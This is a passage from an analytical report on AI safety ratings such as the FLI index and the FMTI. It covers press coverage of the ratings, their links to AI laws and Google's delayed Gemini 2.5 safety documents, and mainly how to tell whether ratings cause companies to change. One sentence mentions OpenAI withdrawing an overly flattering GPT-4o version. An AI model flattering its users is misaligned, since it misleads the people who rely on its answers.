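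FLI had just added an indicator on military work, and Krishan chose a different finding for the headline, Anthropic's reported link to a strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. This was perhaps the worst headline any company got, even though Anthropic had the best grade.

The news agency AFP and the trade publication eWeek wrote more general accounts. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* swapped two companies' ranks, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, though a few paragraphs earlier it had correctly put DeepSeek just behind xAI. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) came out a month later and explained the method most fully.

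| Article | Subject of the headline | Was the method explained? | Company replies | Was FLI's campaigning mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, Dec 2025 | Companies fall short of global standards | Barely | Three of eight | Only that FLI has "raised concerns" |
| Davies, Dec 2025 | AI is less regulated than sandwiches; no company has a plan | Briefly | Two | Yes, its petition |
| The Independent, Dec 2025 | The "most harmful" AI | Barely | Two | No |
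| Kulp, Dec 2025 | Worst grades for existential safety | Briefly | None | Yes, its petition |
| Axios, July 2026 | Companies retreat from pledges | Yes | Mistral | Yes, in general terms |
| AFP, July 2026 | The industry falls short | Briefly | Mistral | No |
| eWeek, Aug 2026 | No company scores above C+ | Yes, most fully | None | No |

None of the seven articles explained that each panellist decides how much weight to give each indicator. Readers who learn from Axios that reviewers "assigned grades across 37 indicators" could easily assume that the grades are point totals. eWeek did warn that the scores are "not certifications" of how safely a model performs, and explained that the final grades are averages of expert opinion.

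The articles that quoted no company left some of FLI's claims unanswered. Tegmark told Kulp that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement. Kulp included no response from Google. Google still hadn't published the policy by July 2026, so Tegmark was probably referring to its answers to FLI's survey.

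eWeek wrote for businesses that buy AI products, and advised them to ask suppliers for current test results, procedures for handling incidents, and an explanation of any important change to a safety commitment. A company may find such questions harder to ignore than a bad headline, because a customer can take its money elsewhere. There is no evidence yet that buyers have followed this advice.

### What readers learned about FLI

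FLI campaigns on the issues it grades, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Readers would want to know this, though it doesn't make the grades wrong. Axios was the most open about FLI's advocacy, covering the panellists' views as well as FLI's, while AFP called FLI a "think tank" and didn't mention the advocacy.

Reuters mentioned that Elon Musk had supported FLI early on, but identified him only as Tesla's chief executive, leaving out the more relevant fact that he founded xAI, one of the companies in the index. Reuters also reported that a group including the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Unlike Davies, it didn't mention that FLI had organised the petition.

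The seven articles also did not report that endorsing this petition is one of the indicators. In its 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the endorsement under information sharing, so a company can earn credit in the index by supporting FLI's campaign. Endorsing the petition probably affects the overall grade as little as answering the survey, which belongs to the same domain. But this indicator is the most direct connection between FLI's campaigning and its grading, and it would have been easy to report.

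Davies and The Independent both quoted Stuart Russell's criticism of the companies and described him as a professor at Berkeley. Neither mentioned that he was on the panel that had graded those companies. Readers might think that an outside expert had looked at the grades and agreed with them.

### One story on many websites

Counting articles is a poor way to measure how much attention journalists give a rating, because several outlets can carry the same item. Here & Now's 83-word item on the index appeared on the websites of public-radio stations in Delaware, Iowa, Arkansas, Charlotte and Memphis, with the same headline and story number on all five. One station filed it under business and another under science and technology, so a quick search could make it look like five newsrooms had each chosen to cover the index.

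News agencies produce the same effect on a larger scale. The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Malaysian newspaper, a Canadian business channel and a Michigan radio station all carried the Reuters story. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Global AI Industry Falls Short on Safety, Think Tank Warns* was a reprint of the AFP story. Of 17 web pages about the two editions of the index, five carry the Here & Now item, four carry the Reuters story, two carry the AFP story and the other six each have their own article, so the 17 pages contain nine pieces of journalism.

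Reprinted copies of a story can also miss its publisher's later updates. The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a version of a Reuters story in which OpenAI had not replied, but a fuller version includes OpenAI's statement. Someone counting company replies across newspapers would get a different answer depending on which version they found.

Separately written articles can share material too. Much of the December coverage drew on FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Reuters used its phrase "far short of emerging global standards" and its quotation from Tegmark, and both Davies and The Independent used its quotation from Russell. The release also stated incorrectly that five companies had taken part in the survey "for the first time", when three of the five had answered before.

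Copies of the same news item still matter for a company's reputation. They reach different listeners, such as those in Memphis and Delaware, and a grade that reaches more people may embarrass a company more. But the copies don't show that many journalists independently judged the index important or its findings correct. On its website, the Future of Life Institute lists 11 outlets that featured the December edition, including The New York Times and Nature. This is good evidence that the index reached a wide audience, but it doesn't show whether anyone at a rated company minded.

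### Ratings in laws and hearings

Tegmark often uses interviews about the grades to argue for binding rules. He told Kulp, for instance, that AI needs an equivalent of the US agency that approves medicines. If lawmakers acted on such arguments, the ratings could affect every company, including those that ignore their grades.

A politician's mention of a rating in a speech is weak evidence that the rating influenced them, because they may simply be collecting facts to support a view they already hold. It is stronger evidence when an official report or committee analysis gives the rating as a reason for a new duty. The best evidence would be a law that contains a rater's indicator, and a drafter's account of where the wording came from.

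The FMTI team has claimed that lawmakers incorporated its index into the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act and an American bill. The dates undermine much of the claim about the Act, because lawmakers had drafted some of those requirements before the index existed. In June 2023, four months before the first FMTI, the European Parliament adopted a negotiating text that already included requirements for developers of foundation models to describe their data sources and the computing power and time they used in training.

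Negotiators agreed the final Act after the first FMTI came out. The Act's list of what developers must document also includes a model's acceptable-use policy, its licence and how the developer distributes it. The FMTI had covered these too, so it could have influenced this part of the Act. But many developers already put such details in their model cards, and the Act does not name the index. The FMTI also gives points for telling the public, whereas the Act requires developers to provide most of this documentation to regulators on request.

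The claim about the American bill is more plausible. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023, two months after the first FMTI. Like the index, it covered training data, computing power and benchmark performance. However, the bill, which never became law, left the Federal Trade Commission to write the standards, so its drafters could have borrowed the index's topics but hardly its detailed scoring.

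Comparing lists can't settle either claim, because competent raters and legislative drafters would ask for many of the same things. A drafter's own account would be much better evidence.

The FMTI's influence is easier to trace through the people who run it. Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, was a vice-chair for the transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Bommasani was also a lead writer of an expert group's June 2025 report on frontier AI for California's governor, Gavin Newsom. The report cited the FMTI's low scores as evidence that companies disclose too little. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, then amended the bill to follow the report's recommendations.

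This is the best example of a rating serving as a reason for a law, although the report drew on much other evidence. Bommasani might have had the same influence without scoring any companies, since governments ask experts for advice anyway. It is hard to separate a rating's effect from that of the person who made it.

Stanford HAI makes a more modest case for the index as a "beacon for policymakers". The FMTI team found the whole industry opaque about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects on society. The industry has remained opaque about several of these subjects through all three editions, and the team argues that lawmakers should concentrate on them. This seems a sensible use of a rating, because a legal duty may be the only way to make companies disclose what years of publicity haven't persuaded them to.

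There is less evidence that lawmakers use the other ratings. No committee analysis or parliamentary debate appears to have cited an FLI grade or a SaferAI percentage as the reason for a legal duty. FLI does work with governments in other ways. In March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to partner with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. Officials can value that help without having looked at a company's grade.

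### The late safety documents for Gemini 2.5

In August 2025, British lawmakers publicly pressed Google DeepMind over a broken pledge. FLI and SaferAI had both ranked the company below OpenAI six weeks earlier, but the lawmakers were not complaining about the rankings.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google promised to "publicly report" what its models could do and what risks they posed, and to say whether outsiders, such as government institutes, had tested them. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on its most powerful new models. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The dates below come mainly from TIME, and the June entry comes from Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

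| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini calls the release "experimental" and says a model card will come with the production launch |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document about specific tests |
| Late June | Google appears to publish a longer report, after promising one in May |
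| 29 August | 60 members of the British Parliament accuse Google of violating its pledge |

The "experimental" label was a weak excuse, because within days Google had made the model available to all its hundreds of millions of free users. The delay mattered because the public had been using the model for a month before learning, from the document of 28 April, that Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking. The improvements had not yet reached a level Google considered dangerous.

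The parliamentarians' letter can't have caused Google to publish these documents, since it came two months after the last of them. Earlier criticism may have helped persuade it to. Fortune reported on 9 April that Google appeared to have broken its promises, and a week later Google published the first model card. According to Nolan, the model was still a preview then, so Google published the card sooner than its head of product had indicated.

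The letter coincided with one new disclosure. Google had previously left a journalist's question about government testing unanswered, but now told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It added that the institute, a British government body, had received the model only after its public release.

The signatories asked Google to go further by counting a model as deployed once the public can use it, setting a timetable for publishing safety reports, and naming its testers and the dates of their work for every release. In the statements that TIME and Nolan quote, Google said it was keeping its commitments but agreed to none of these requests.

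PauseAI, the activist group that organised the letter, told TIME that it had focused on Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The group evidently didn't choose Google because of a low grade. If it had been choosing by grade, it would have picked xAI, which both raters ranked below Google DeepMind that July and which hadn't published any safety report for its new model, Grok 4.

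A pledge is also more useful to politicians than a grade. Lawmakers could quote the pledge Google had signed and give the date on which Google broke it. If they had complained about a C-, Google could have disputed the method, as it did when journalists asked about the ratings. The FMTI team mentioned the lawmakers' scrutiny of Google when it announced its 2025 scores that December, but there is no sign that the lawmakers had relied on a rater.

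### Ratings that start from government rules

Governments influenced safety ratings before any of the main ratings had a second edition. On 27 October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first international AI safety summit, the British government published 42 recommended safety practices for developers. Six companies released their own safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then scored those policies against the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge.

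A Leverhulme group of 15 researchers gave each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one if it possibly met it and none if it did not. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic came first with 82% of the available points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75% each), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%). Two years later, SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework only 34%. That score was lower largely because SaferAI wrote deliberately demanding criteria, while the Leverhulme group used a government's list of what companies should already be doing.

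The companies published their policies because the government asked them to, and the scores came afterwards. Scoring made the six policies comparable and revealed gaps that would have been hard to see by reading each one separately. For example, no company had adequately prepared to withdraw a model quickly in an emergency, and only Anthropic had published a policy on what it would do as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published such policies, but they were already writing them, so this isn't evidence that the scores had an effect.

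Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also advised the government to tighten the recommendation to "conduct research to advance AI safety". Every company had met it, which suggested to them that it was too vague. Raters can help lawmakers by identifying such requirements. A requirement that every company meets, including those that do badly on nearly everything else, is probably too easy to meet.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now builds the law into its index more systematically. For each domain, its staff list the most relevant legal provisions and show them to the panel next to the evidence about companies. Earlier mapping covered the EU's code of practice, and in 2026 FLI added California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The provisions serve as background, and panellists remain free to grade as they like. They may disagree, for example, about how much credit a company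 deserves for doing what the law already requires.

Some indicators depend more directly on government initiatives. Companies can earn credit for signing the EU's code, keeping the promises they made in Seoul, and reporting to a voluntary scheme run by the G7 countries. FLI goes beyond these initiatives in places, most clearly in its existential safety domain, where companies get their worst grades. FLI included that domain because the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover the subject.

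The Chinese developers' grades show how much a legal system can contribute to a rating. FLI includes a summary of Chinese regulation so that panellists don't judge these companies only by American and European habits of publishing policies. In the 2026 edition, it wrote of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", attributing most of the credit they received to rules they have to follow.

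## Why cause is hard to establish

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had marked the company down for keeping most of the policy private. To measure the grade's effect, we would need to know when Anthropic would have published the policy without the grade. If it would have published in the same month, the grade had no effect. If it would have published a year later, the grade brought publication forward by a year. If it would never have published, outsiders can read the policy only because of the grade.

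The effect of any rating is a subtraction of this kind:

effect = what the company does with the rating − what it would have done without the rating

The second term is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Comparing the company with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because it might have changed anyway:

conduct after − conduct before = effect of the rating + change that would have happened anyway

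If we measure conduct by the rater's own score, the change we see after a rating also includes any rise in the score that comes from measurement rather than better conduct. Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without the rating by looking at how similar unrated companies changed, but this is difficult for AI developers.

### Few companies, and almost none without a rating

FLI graded nine developers in July 2026, and the FMTI team scored 13 in 2025. In groups this small, one unusual company can decide the result. The eight developers that appeared in both of the first two FMTI editions each gained between 1 and 50 points, and AI21 Labs accounted for a third of their combined gain.

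It is also hard to find a leading developer that nobody has rated. FLI doesn't grade Amazon or Cohere, but the FMTI team has scored Amazon, and SaferAI has scored Cohere's safety framework. Companies with no rating tend to be smaller or newer. They have fewer policy staff and fewer journalists watching them, so they might have developed differently from the leaders even without ratings.

Several raters also criticise the same companies at the same time. SaferAI and FLI published ratings on the same day in July 2025, based partly on the same evidence, so if a company improved that autumn, nobody could tell which rating had led to the change. This matters less if the question is whether ratings have any effect at all.

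Scores from different years are hard to compare, so a longer record of them may not help establish cause. The FMTI team left only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged in 2025, and FLI changes its panel and gives companies credit for answering its survey.

A rating's effect is also hard to measure because a company may improve before its grade appears, knowing the grade is coming. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015), a study of pollution ratings, compares this to employers raising wages to keep a union out. FLI sent its 2026 survey in April and published its grades in July. If a company fixed a policy in May to earn a better grade, a researcher who took June as the "before" date would count the fix as part of the company's starting point and miss the rating's effect. The starting point has to be a time when the company didn't expect a rating, which for most leading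 developers means before October 2023, when the first FMTI came out.

### Laws, pledges and lawsuits

Governments were pressing the rated companies about the same documents during the same months. Between each edition of FLI's index and the next, there was at least one legal or political event that could explain why a company's safety framework improved.

| Period | Pledges and laws |
|---|---|
| Dec 2024 to July 2025 | Deadline for the safety frameworks that companies pledged in Seoul (February 2025); EU publishes its code of practice (10 July 2025) |
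| July to Dec 2025 | **EU duties for developers of general-purpose models begin (2 August 2025)**; California enacts SB 53 (29 September 2025) |
| Dec 2025 to July 2026 | New York enacts the RAISE Act (December 2025) and amends it (27 March 2026); **SB 53 takes effect (1 January 2026)** |
| After July 2026 | EU's power to fine these developers due to begin (2 August 2026); **RAISE Act takes effect (1 January 2027)** |

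The EU's duties apply whether or not a company signs the voluntary code. They began in August 2025 for new models, while developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Because the legal pressure has no single start date, its effects are harder to separate from those of other influences.

The duties in New York's RAISE Act have not begun, so the Act can so far explain only what companies did to prepare for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor signed the original bill while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the two states require identical safety frameworks. A company that already complies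 in California will have little to add, so the Act may explain little about safety frameworks even after its duties begin in January. Other parts of the Act could matter more, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some provisions as a marked departure from California's law, and a new state office can write further rules.

These laws make the effect of ratings especially hard to isolate because they put their heaviest duties on large developers, which are also the companies that raters choose. A small developer may face neither these duties nor a rating. If the large companies write better frameworks and the small ones don't, the laws are as plausible an explanation as the ratings.

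Other causes can hide a rating's effect. Copyright lawsuits, for example, give companies a reason to say less about their training data. If a company disclosed one thing about its data because of a rating and withheld another on its lawyers' advice, its score could stay the same even though the rating had worked. Incidents can also prompt changes that might be credited to a rating. After OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it had good reason to review how it tests models before release, whatever grade FLI gave it.

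### Comparing the change in two groups

Researchers often deal with such causes through a difference-in-differences, which compares the change among rated companies with the change among unrated ones:

effect = (rated after − rated before) − (unrated after − unrated before)

Suppose a researcher counts how many of 20 safety practices the average company follows before and after a new rating.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
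|---|---|---|---|
| Rated companies | 8 | 13 | +5 |
| Unrated companies | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The estimated effect is (13 − 8) − (9 − 6) = 2 practices. The rated companies adopted five more practices, but the unrated companies adopted three more in the same period, so the method treats three of the five as changes that would have happened anyway. The rated companies' higher starting point does not affect the estimate. Anything that changes both groups' counts by the same amount, such as an industry-wide scandal or a change in the scoring, also cancels out.

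This calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rating. Suppose instead that a new law applied only to the rated companies and made each of them adopt two practices during this period. The rating then had no effect, but the formula still gives 2. Or suppose there was no such law, but the unrated companies adopted one of their three practices because they expected to be rated next. Without the rating, both groups would have adopted two, so its true effect on the rated companies was 3. The data in the table are the same in every case, so they can't show which effect is correct.

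Nobody can prove the assumption, because it concerns what would have happened without the rating. A researcher can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the rating. For AI developers there are few such years, since most of these companies had only recently begun to publish safety policies when the first FMTI appeared.

### The FMTI's returning companies and newcomers

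The 2024 FMTI seems to offer a chance to test this on real data. It scored 14 developers, eight of which had also been scored in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues found that the six newcomers scored about one point lower than those eight.

| Group | Oct 2023 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight returning developers | 39.4 | 58.3 | +18.9 |
| Six newcomers | Not scored | 57.5 | Unknown |

These scores can't show whether a previous rating raises a company's score by a point or has almost no effect, because the formula needs four numbers and one of them, the newcomers' 2023 score, doesn't exist. If the newcomers would have scored 50 in 2023, they improved by 7.5 points, and the estimated effect of having been rated before is 11.4 points. If they would have scored 30, they improved by 27.5 points, and the estimated effect is −8.6 points. Both starting scores are plausible, since companies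 in the 2023 edition scored from 12 to 54.

Even if the missing number were available, the newcomers would make a poor unrated comparison group. They answered the same 100 questions as everyone else and had the same chance to dispute their draft scores. Two of them, Aleph Alpha and Writer, earned about half of their points with information they had never published before. Aleph Alpha disclosed that everyone who labels its data is an employee working in Germany. The newcomers could also read the 2023 indicators and results before answering. At most, the comparison could show what an extra round of rating adds. The two groups would score alike whether the index had greatly changed all 14 companies or changed none of them.

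The returning developers and the newcomers differ in other ways. Two companies from the 2023 edition, Cohere and Inflection, declined to take part. Their 2023 scores had averaged about 27, so the returning group had lost some of its weakest members. Three of the six newcomers released their models' weights openly, compared with three of the eight returning developers. Open developers tend to score higher, so this difference favors the newcomers. Bommasani and colleagues note that returning companies may have found the reports easier to write because they had already argued over their scores once. That advantage would raise their scores without any change in their practices.

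A one-point gap between such small groups means very little. Randomly dividing these 14 developers into groups of eight and six would typically produce averages about six points apart. Excluding Adept, a newcomer that scored 33, would raise the newcomers' average to 62.4 and put them four points ahead.

Bommasani and colleagues took the idea for this comparison from two audits of face-recognition software. The first audit found that the error rates of products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii differed widely across demographic groups. A year later, those three companies had reduced the disparities considerably, while products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had disparities about as large as the original three had started with. This is better evidence than the FMTI comparison, because the auditors tested the products themselves and the first audit really had left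 out Amazon and Kairos. But nobody measured Amazon and Kairos at the start, so this comparison, too, lacks a baseline for the companies that weren't audited.

A researcher could still try to estimate 2023 FMTI scores for the six newcomers. The 2023 team scored companies from public documents using a fixed search procedure, and the researcher could apply it to whatever the newcomers had published by October 2023, using archived copies of their websites. That would show whether the newcomers started from a similar level to the companies scored in 2023, but they still couldn't serve as an unrated comparison group for 2024, because they were rated that year too.

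### What environmental ratings did to polluters

Chatterji and Toffel (2010) had a much better opportunity to establish cause in *How firms respond to being rated*. KLD Research and Analytics, an American agency, rated companies' environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies, and it later extended its ratings to many more firms. The newly added companies hadn't asked to be rated, so their ratings were unlikely to result from their own decisions to clean up. Chatterji and Toffel followed several hundred companies through the change.

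The researchers compared the pollution of newly rated companies with that of unrated ones. They could use the same measure for both because American plants in many industries must report their toxic chemical releases to the government whether or not anyone rates their owner. According to Sharkey and Bromley's summary, companies whose first rating was poor reduced their emissions more than unrated companies or companies with better ratings did.

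This is good evidence that a bad rating can change what a company does as well as what it publishes. But KLD didn't assign poor ratings at random, so the companies that received them may have had more waste that was easy to cut. The companies also reported their own emissions, which leaves some room for misreporting, as Sharkey and Bromley acknowledge.

The result is hard to apply to AI, partly because there are few developers. Investors used KLD's ratings to choose shares, but no comparable group is known to trade on FLI's grades. AI also has no equivalent of pounds of toxic chemicals, a quantity that every company must report and that is directly related to the harm.

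Factories and AI developers also differ in the cheapest way to improve a rating. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest reaction from companies that could improve at low cost. A factory can do that by fixing leaks or replacing a toxic solvent with a water-based cleaner, which reduces its pollution. For an AI developer, the cheapest way is usually to publish a document, so the same pressure could improve its paperwork without making its AI safer.

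Good ratings may make companies behave worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports that companies gave less after a rater had labelled them generous. The researchers suspect that managers feared looking careless with shareholders' money and disliked the extra scrutiny. The companies had been more generous for many years before the rating, so the drop was probably not just a return to normal after one unusual year. If AI ratings worked the same way, they could lead the worst companies to improve and the best to relax their efforts, and an average across all companies would hide both effects.

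Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and found that rated companies tended to pollute less as KLD rated more of their competitors. Unrated companies showed the same pattern only in heavily regulated industries, such as chemicals and oil refining. This is a correlation, but it suggests that ratings can affect unrated companies where regulators are active. Those companies would then be a poor comparison group, because subtracting their improvement from that of rated companies would remove part of the ratings' effect.

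Poorly rated companies responded to their competitors' ratings only where regulation was heavy or competition was strong. Ratings and laws may therefore work best together, which would make it hard to say which one caused a change. Suppose a company would ignore a bad grade if there were no law, and would write only a vague document to satisfy the law if nobody graded it, but writes a serious framework when it faces both. Taking away either the law or the grade would remove the whole improvement.

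### An experiment with cities

The cleanest way to create a comparison group is to choose it at random. Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019) did this in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, with a Chinese environmental group that rates how openly cities report on pollution. Like the FMTI, the rating runs from 0 to 100 and gives points for publishing particular kinds of information. The researchers scored 50 cities that had never been rated, published the scores of 25 chosen at random, and kept the other 25 scores secret, even from the cities themselves.

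| Group | Before | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Secret scores | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

After two years, scores had risen 13.5 points in the rated cities (from 39.9 to 53.4) and 6.5 points in the unrated cities (from 39.8 to 46.3), so the effect of the rating was 7 points. Someone who looked only at the rated cities would have credited the rating with all 13.5 points, nearly twice its effect. The other 6.5 points came mostly from the central government, which was demanding more openness from every city.

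The 7-point figure may be too low, because here too the ratings affected unrated cities. An unrated city improved almost as much as a rated one if another city in its province had a published score. The second-year result is about the same size as the first-year result but less statistically certain.

Only five of the ten officials interviewed in rated cities had heard of the rating. Anderson and colleagues think the rating worked mainly by making it easier for higher levels of government to catch cities that broke the rules. A rating can evidently change an organisation even if its staff truthfully say they never thought about it, so interviews can miss its effect.

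The findings from cities may not apply to AI companies, because AI executives don't depend on superiors for promotion in the way that Chinese officials do. The researchers also picked cities that they expected to respond. But Tang, Liu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with heavily polluting companies listed on China's stock markets (*Informal regulation by nongovernmental organizations enhances corporate compliance*, 2023). Companies disclosed more about their environmental record after learning that a nongovernmental group was monitoring them, especially if they had disclosed little before. Threats to report them to regulators or to the market both worked, although companies with strong political connections ignored the threat to report them to regulators.

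Both experiments measured disclosure. They make it more believable that the FMTI caused some of the new disclosures in 2024, but can't show whether a rating would make an AI developer test its models more carefully.

### Studies that AI raters could run

FLI added companies to its index at different times: DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. A researcher could score all three from archived documents and check whether each improved when it entered the index, compared with those still outside it. But three is a very small sample, and FLI presumably adds a company when it becomes important, which is also when regulators and customers start to ask questions.

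A rater could remove that problem by choosing new entrants at random and secretly scoring the rest, as Anderson and colleagues did. But there are again too few companies. If a rater randomly split ten companies into two groups of five, the groups' average gains would typically differ by about eight points by chance alone, judging by how much developers' gains varied between the first two FMTI editions. An effect as large as the one in the Chinese cities would therefore be undetectable.

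Randomising the indicators is more promising, because it doesn't require more companies. The FMTI team could write 60 new indicators, choose 30 at random to publish and score, and use public documents to track each company on the other 30 without disclosing them. A new law or a new chief executive would affect both sets about equally, so each company would serve as its own comparison. If companies improved more on the published indicators, the rating would be the likely reason. FLI could similarly write ten sensible recommendations for a company, publish five at random and check all ten a year later.

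Comparing published indicators with unpublished ones can misstate a rating's effect. A company that writes a document to satisfy a published indicator may also satisfy unpublished ones, which would make the effect look too small. It may also neglect the areas covered by unpublished indicators to work on the published ones, which would make the effect look too large. To tell these apart, the team would need to check whether conduct on the unpublished indicators got better or worse. Secret indicators would also look odd in a transparency index, though the team could deposit the full list with a third party and reveal it afterwards. A rater may reasonably refuse to withhold five of its ten recommendations if it believes all of them are urgent.

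The team already has a rough version of this experiment, because it retired or rewrote most of its indicators in 2025. If companies then disclosed less on the retired indicators but just as much on the rest, that would suggest the index had been sustaining disclosure. But the team didn't choose which indicators to retire at random, and companies may have lost interest in some subjects for the same reasons the team did.

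Raters could also send their requests in random order. FLI could email its survey to half of the companies in April and the rest in June, instead of to all of them on the same day, and compare the two groups' public policies at the end of May. This would take almost no extra effort, and every company would still get the survey. But it would test only the effect of being asked, and only over a few weeks, which is too short for a company to reorganise its safety testing. FLI also publishes its questions, so a company can prepare before the email arrives, and the test would work best for questions that FLI had never asked before.

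A change in a rater's method offers another way to test whether ratings affect what companies do. In April 2020 the data company Refinitiv announced a new way of calculating its environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Scores fell by 7.8 points on average, and some moved by as much as 25, although the companies had done nothing to cause it. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) uses this change to test whether companies that lost points then worked to win them back. The 2025 rewrite of the FMTI could be used in the same way. The team would first have to rescore the 2024 reports under the new indicators to find out how many points each company lost to the rewrite alone. It could then check whether the companies that lost the most improved the most in the next edition. The team would have to allow for companies with lower scores also having more easy points left to earn.

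These designs can't show a change in safety practice if the outcome they measure is another disclosure. Researchers need an outcome that the rater doesn't score and that a company can't improve by filling in a form. They could test models directly, as Artificial Analysis does, but with tests that developers haven't seen, and compare models released before and after a company's first grade. They could also ask outside testers how many days they had with each model before its release. These measures would address measurement gains, but researchers would still need a comparison group to separate the effect of ratings from that of new laws.

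Interviews could help explain why companies changed their practices, which scores alone can't do. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kogen of an index that ranks technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the rater's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Researchers could study AI ratings the same way, ideally with access to the companies' own records. An email from before a policy change, in which a manager cites a grade as the reason for it, would be stronger evidence of cause than another year of scores.
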